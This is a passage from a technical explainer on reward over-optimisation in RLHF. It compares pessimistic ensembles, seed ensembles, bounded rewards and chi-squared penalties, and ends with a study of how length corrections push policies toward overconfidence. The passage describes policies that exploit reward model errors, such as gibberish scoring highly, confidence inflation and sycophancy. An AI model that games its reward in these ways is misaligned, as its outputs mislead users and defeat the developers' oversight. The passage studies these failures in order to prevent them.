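$$\min_i\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2) - m\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

In each batch, the policy is fitted to whichever reward model it already matches best. The second term penalises the policy for making the reference policy's usual responses very unlikely. With $\gamma$ above zero, training with even a single reward model is a form of pessimism, because the policy can match a nearby reward function instead if that keeps it closer to the reference policy.

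The length experiment used five reward models for each training set, each trained on a subset in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. The pessimistic ensemble was generally the best method when the data favoured short summaries. In those runs, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained mostly on pairs where the longer summary won.

Fisch and colleagues built the ensemble around length because they knew it was the problem. A developer who doesn't know what the bias is can't do that. Fisch and colleagues saw no gain when they instead used checkpoints from a single reward model's training as the ensemble. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO also brought no benefit over the distillation methods, so the finite, graded targets seem to matter more than the penalty.

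### What ensembles can detect

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested a kind of ensemble that takes less compute, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

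Suppose one of five reward models gives the gibberish response D a score of 4 and the others correctly give it 0. The mean score is 0.8, the minimum is 0, and the mean minus half the variance is −0.48. The mean ranks D above C, the worst of the real answers, but the other two measures do not.

With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, neither cautious rule over-optimised. With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by around 30% over a single reward model, and by around 75% when Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels. Taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores did lead to over-optimisation with these noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

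Each of these rules produces one number per response, which can be used directly as a regression target. The developer should first centre each model's scores within a prompt, for the same reason that Fisch and colleagues subtract the reference average.

An ensemble detects an error only where its members disagree. If all five models gave D a score of 4, the variance would be zero and the minimum would still be 4. Models that share a pretrained network and a dataset are likely to share many errors, especially those that come from the annotators. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The experiments with gold models may understate this problem, because random label noise affects each model somewhat differently, while a systematic human bias affects all of them alike.

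### Bounded rewards and stronger penalties

Instead of looking for errors, a developer can limit the damage that any one score can do. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a reward called Preference As Reward. It compares each response with $M$ reference responses $y'_1, \dots, y'_M$ to the same prompt and averages the predicted chances of winning:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y'_j)\big).$$

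The result lies between 0 and 1, and any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels inside the sigmoid. It resembles the quantile reward in QRPO, but it counts a narrow win as little more than half a win.

With A as the only reference response, B's score becomes 0.731 and D's becomes 0.953. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.22, while the gap between B and A shrinks only from 1 to 0.23. The policy can therefore improve more before the error dominates. As $\beta$ falls, D overtakes B when the policy prefers B to A by about 10 to 1 with the raw scores, but only at about 230 to 1 with the bounded scores.

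Bounding doesn't change the order of the scores, however, and D is still at the top. A small enough $\beta$, or enough rounds of REBEL, would eventually lead to the same gibberish. (Constraints on the average reward, as in the work of Moskovitz and colleagues, would stop earlier, but the developer has to know where quality peaks.)

Another option is to change the penalty. The KL divergence is a weak obstacle to a rare response with a very high score, because it allows probabilities to grow exponentially with reward. In chi-PO, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the probability ratio $z = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The implicit reward changes from $\beta\log z$ to

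$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

For large $z$, the first term dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If a response scores 10 points above a typical one whose probability stays the same, then at $\beta = 1$ its probability is multiplied by about 22,000 under the KL penalty, but by only 8.8 under the combined penalty. With the raw scores in the example, D overtakes B at $\beta = 0.35$ under the KL penalty, but only at $\beta = 0.004$ under the combined one, when A's probability is already almost zero.

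Chi-PO puts the new implicit reward into the DPO loss. The same substitution works for regression on reward gaps, since the unknown constant for each prompt still cancels. The disadvantage is that the penalty holds back answers the reference policy rarely gives, whether they are good or bad, so the policy would be just as slow to adopt D if D were an excellent answer. Like bounding, the penalty also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it delays the failure but doesn't remove its cause.

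### When a correction moves the problem

Developers who know about a bias in the reward often correct the reward itself, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a correction can make the policy exploit another bias instead.

Removing one bias from a reward model can increase the effect of another. Suppose that length and expressed confidence each have a variance of 1 across the reference policy's responses, are jointly normally distributed, and have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers tend to contain more hedging. A flawed reward model adds 1 point per unit of each. In the exact solution with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the average of both by 0.5, since each bias partly offsets the other. If the developer removes the reward for length and leaves the reward for confidence unchanged,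 average length falls to 0.5 below the reference policy's average, and average confidence rises to 1 above it, double the previous increase.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each value.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
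|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC, 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change, so the correction would have looked successful to someone who checked only length and MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty is the likely cause of the damage. How it caused the damage is less clear. The paper's explanation, that the reward for confidence took over, may be right, but a model trained to be brief might also lose accuracy because it leaves out useful intermediate text.

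They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. Their construction changes only the reference policy, keeping the same reward model, correction and test set. The test results are identical, but the correction improves the optimised policy in one case and makes it worse in another. Because the proof concerns the KL-regularised optimum, switching from reinforcement learning to regression doesn't avoid the problem.

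Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a substitution. Some may still have worked. Twelve were reported to produce better policies after training, but too few other traits were measured to show that no new bias had appeared. To check a correction, they recommend optimising at least two different reference policies against the corrected reward, with best-of-$n$ or a short training run, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the new outputs. Even this can only rule out substitution among the measured traits.
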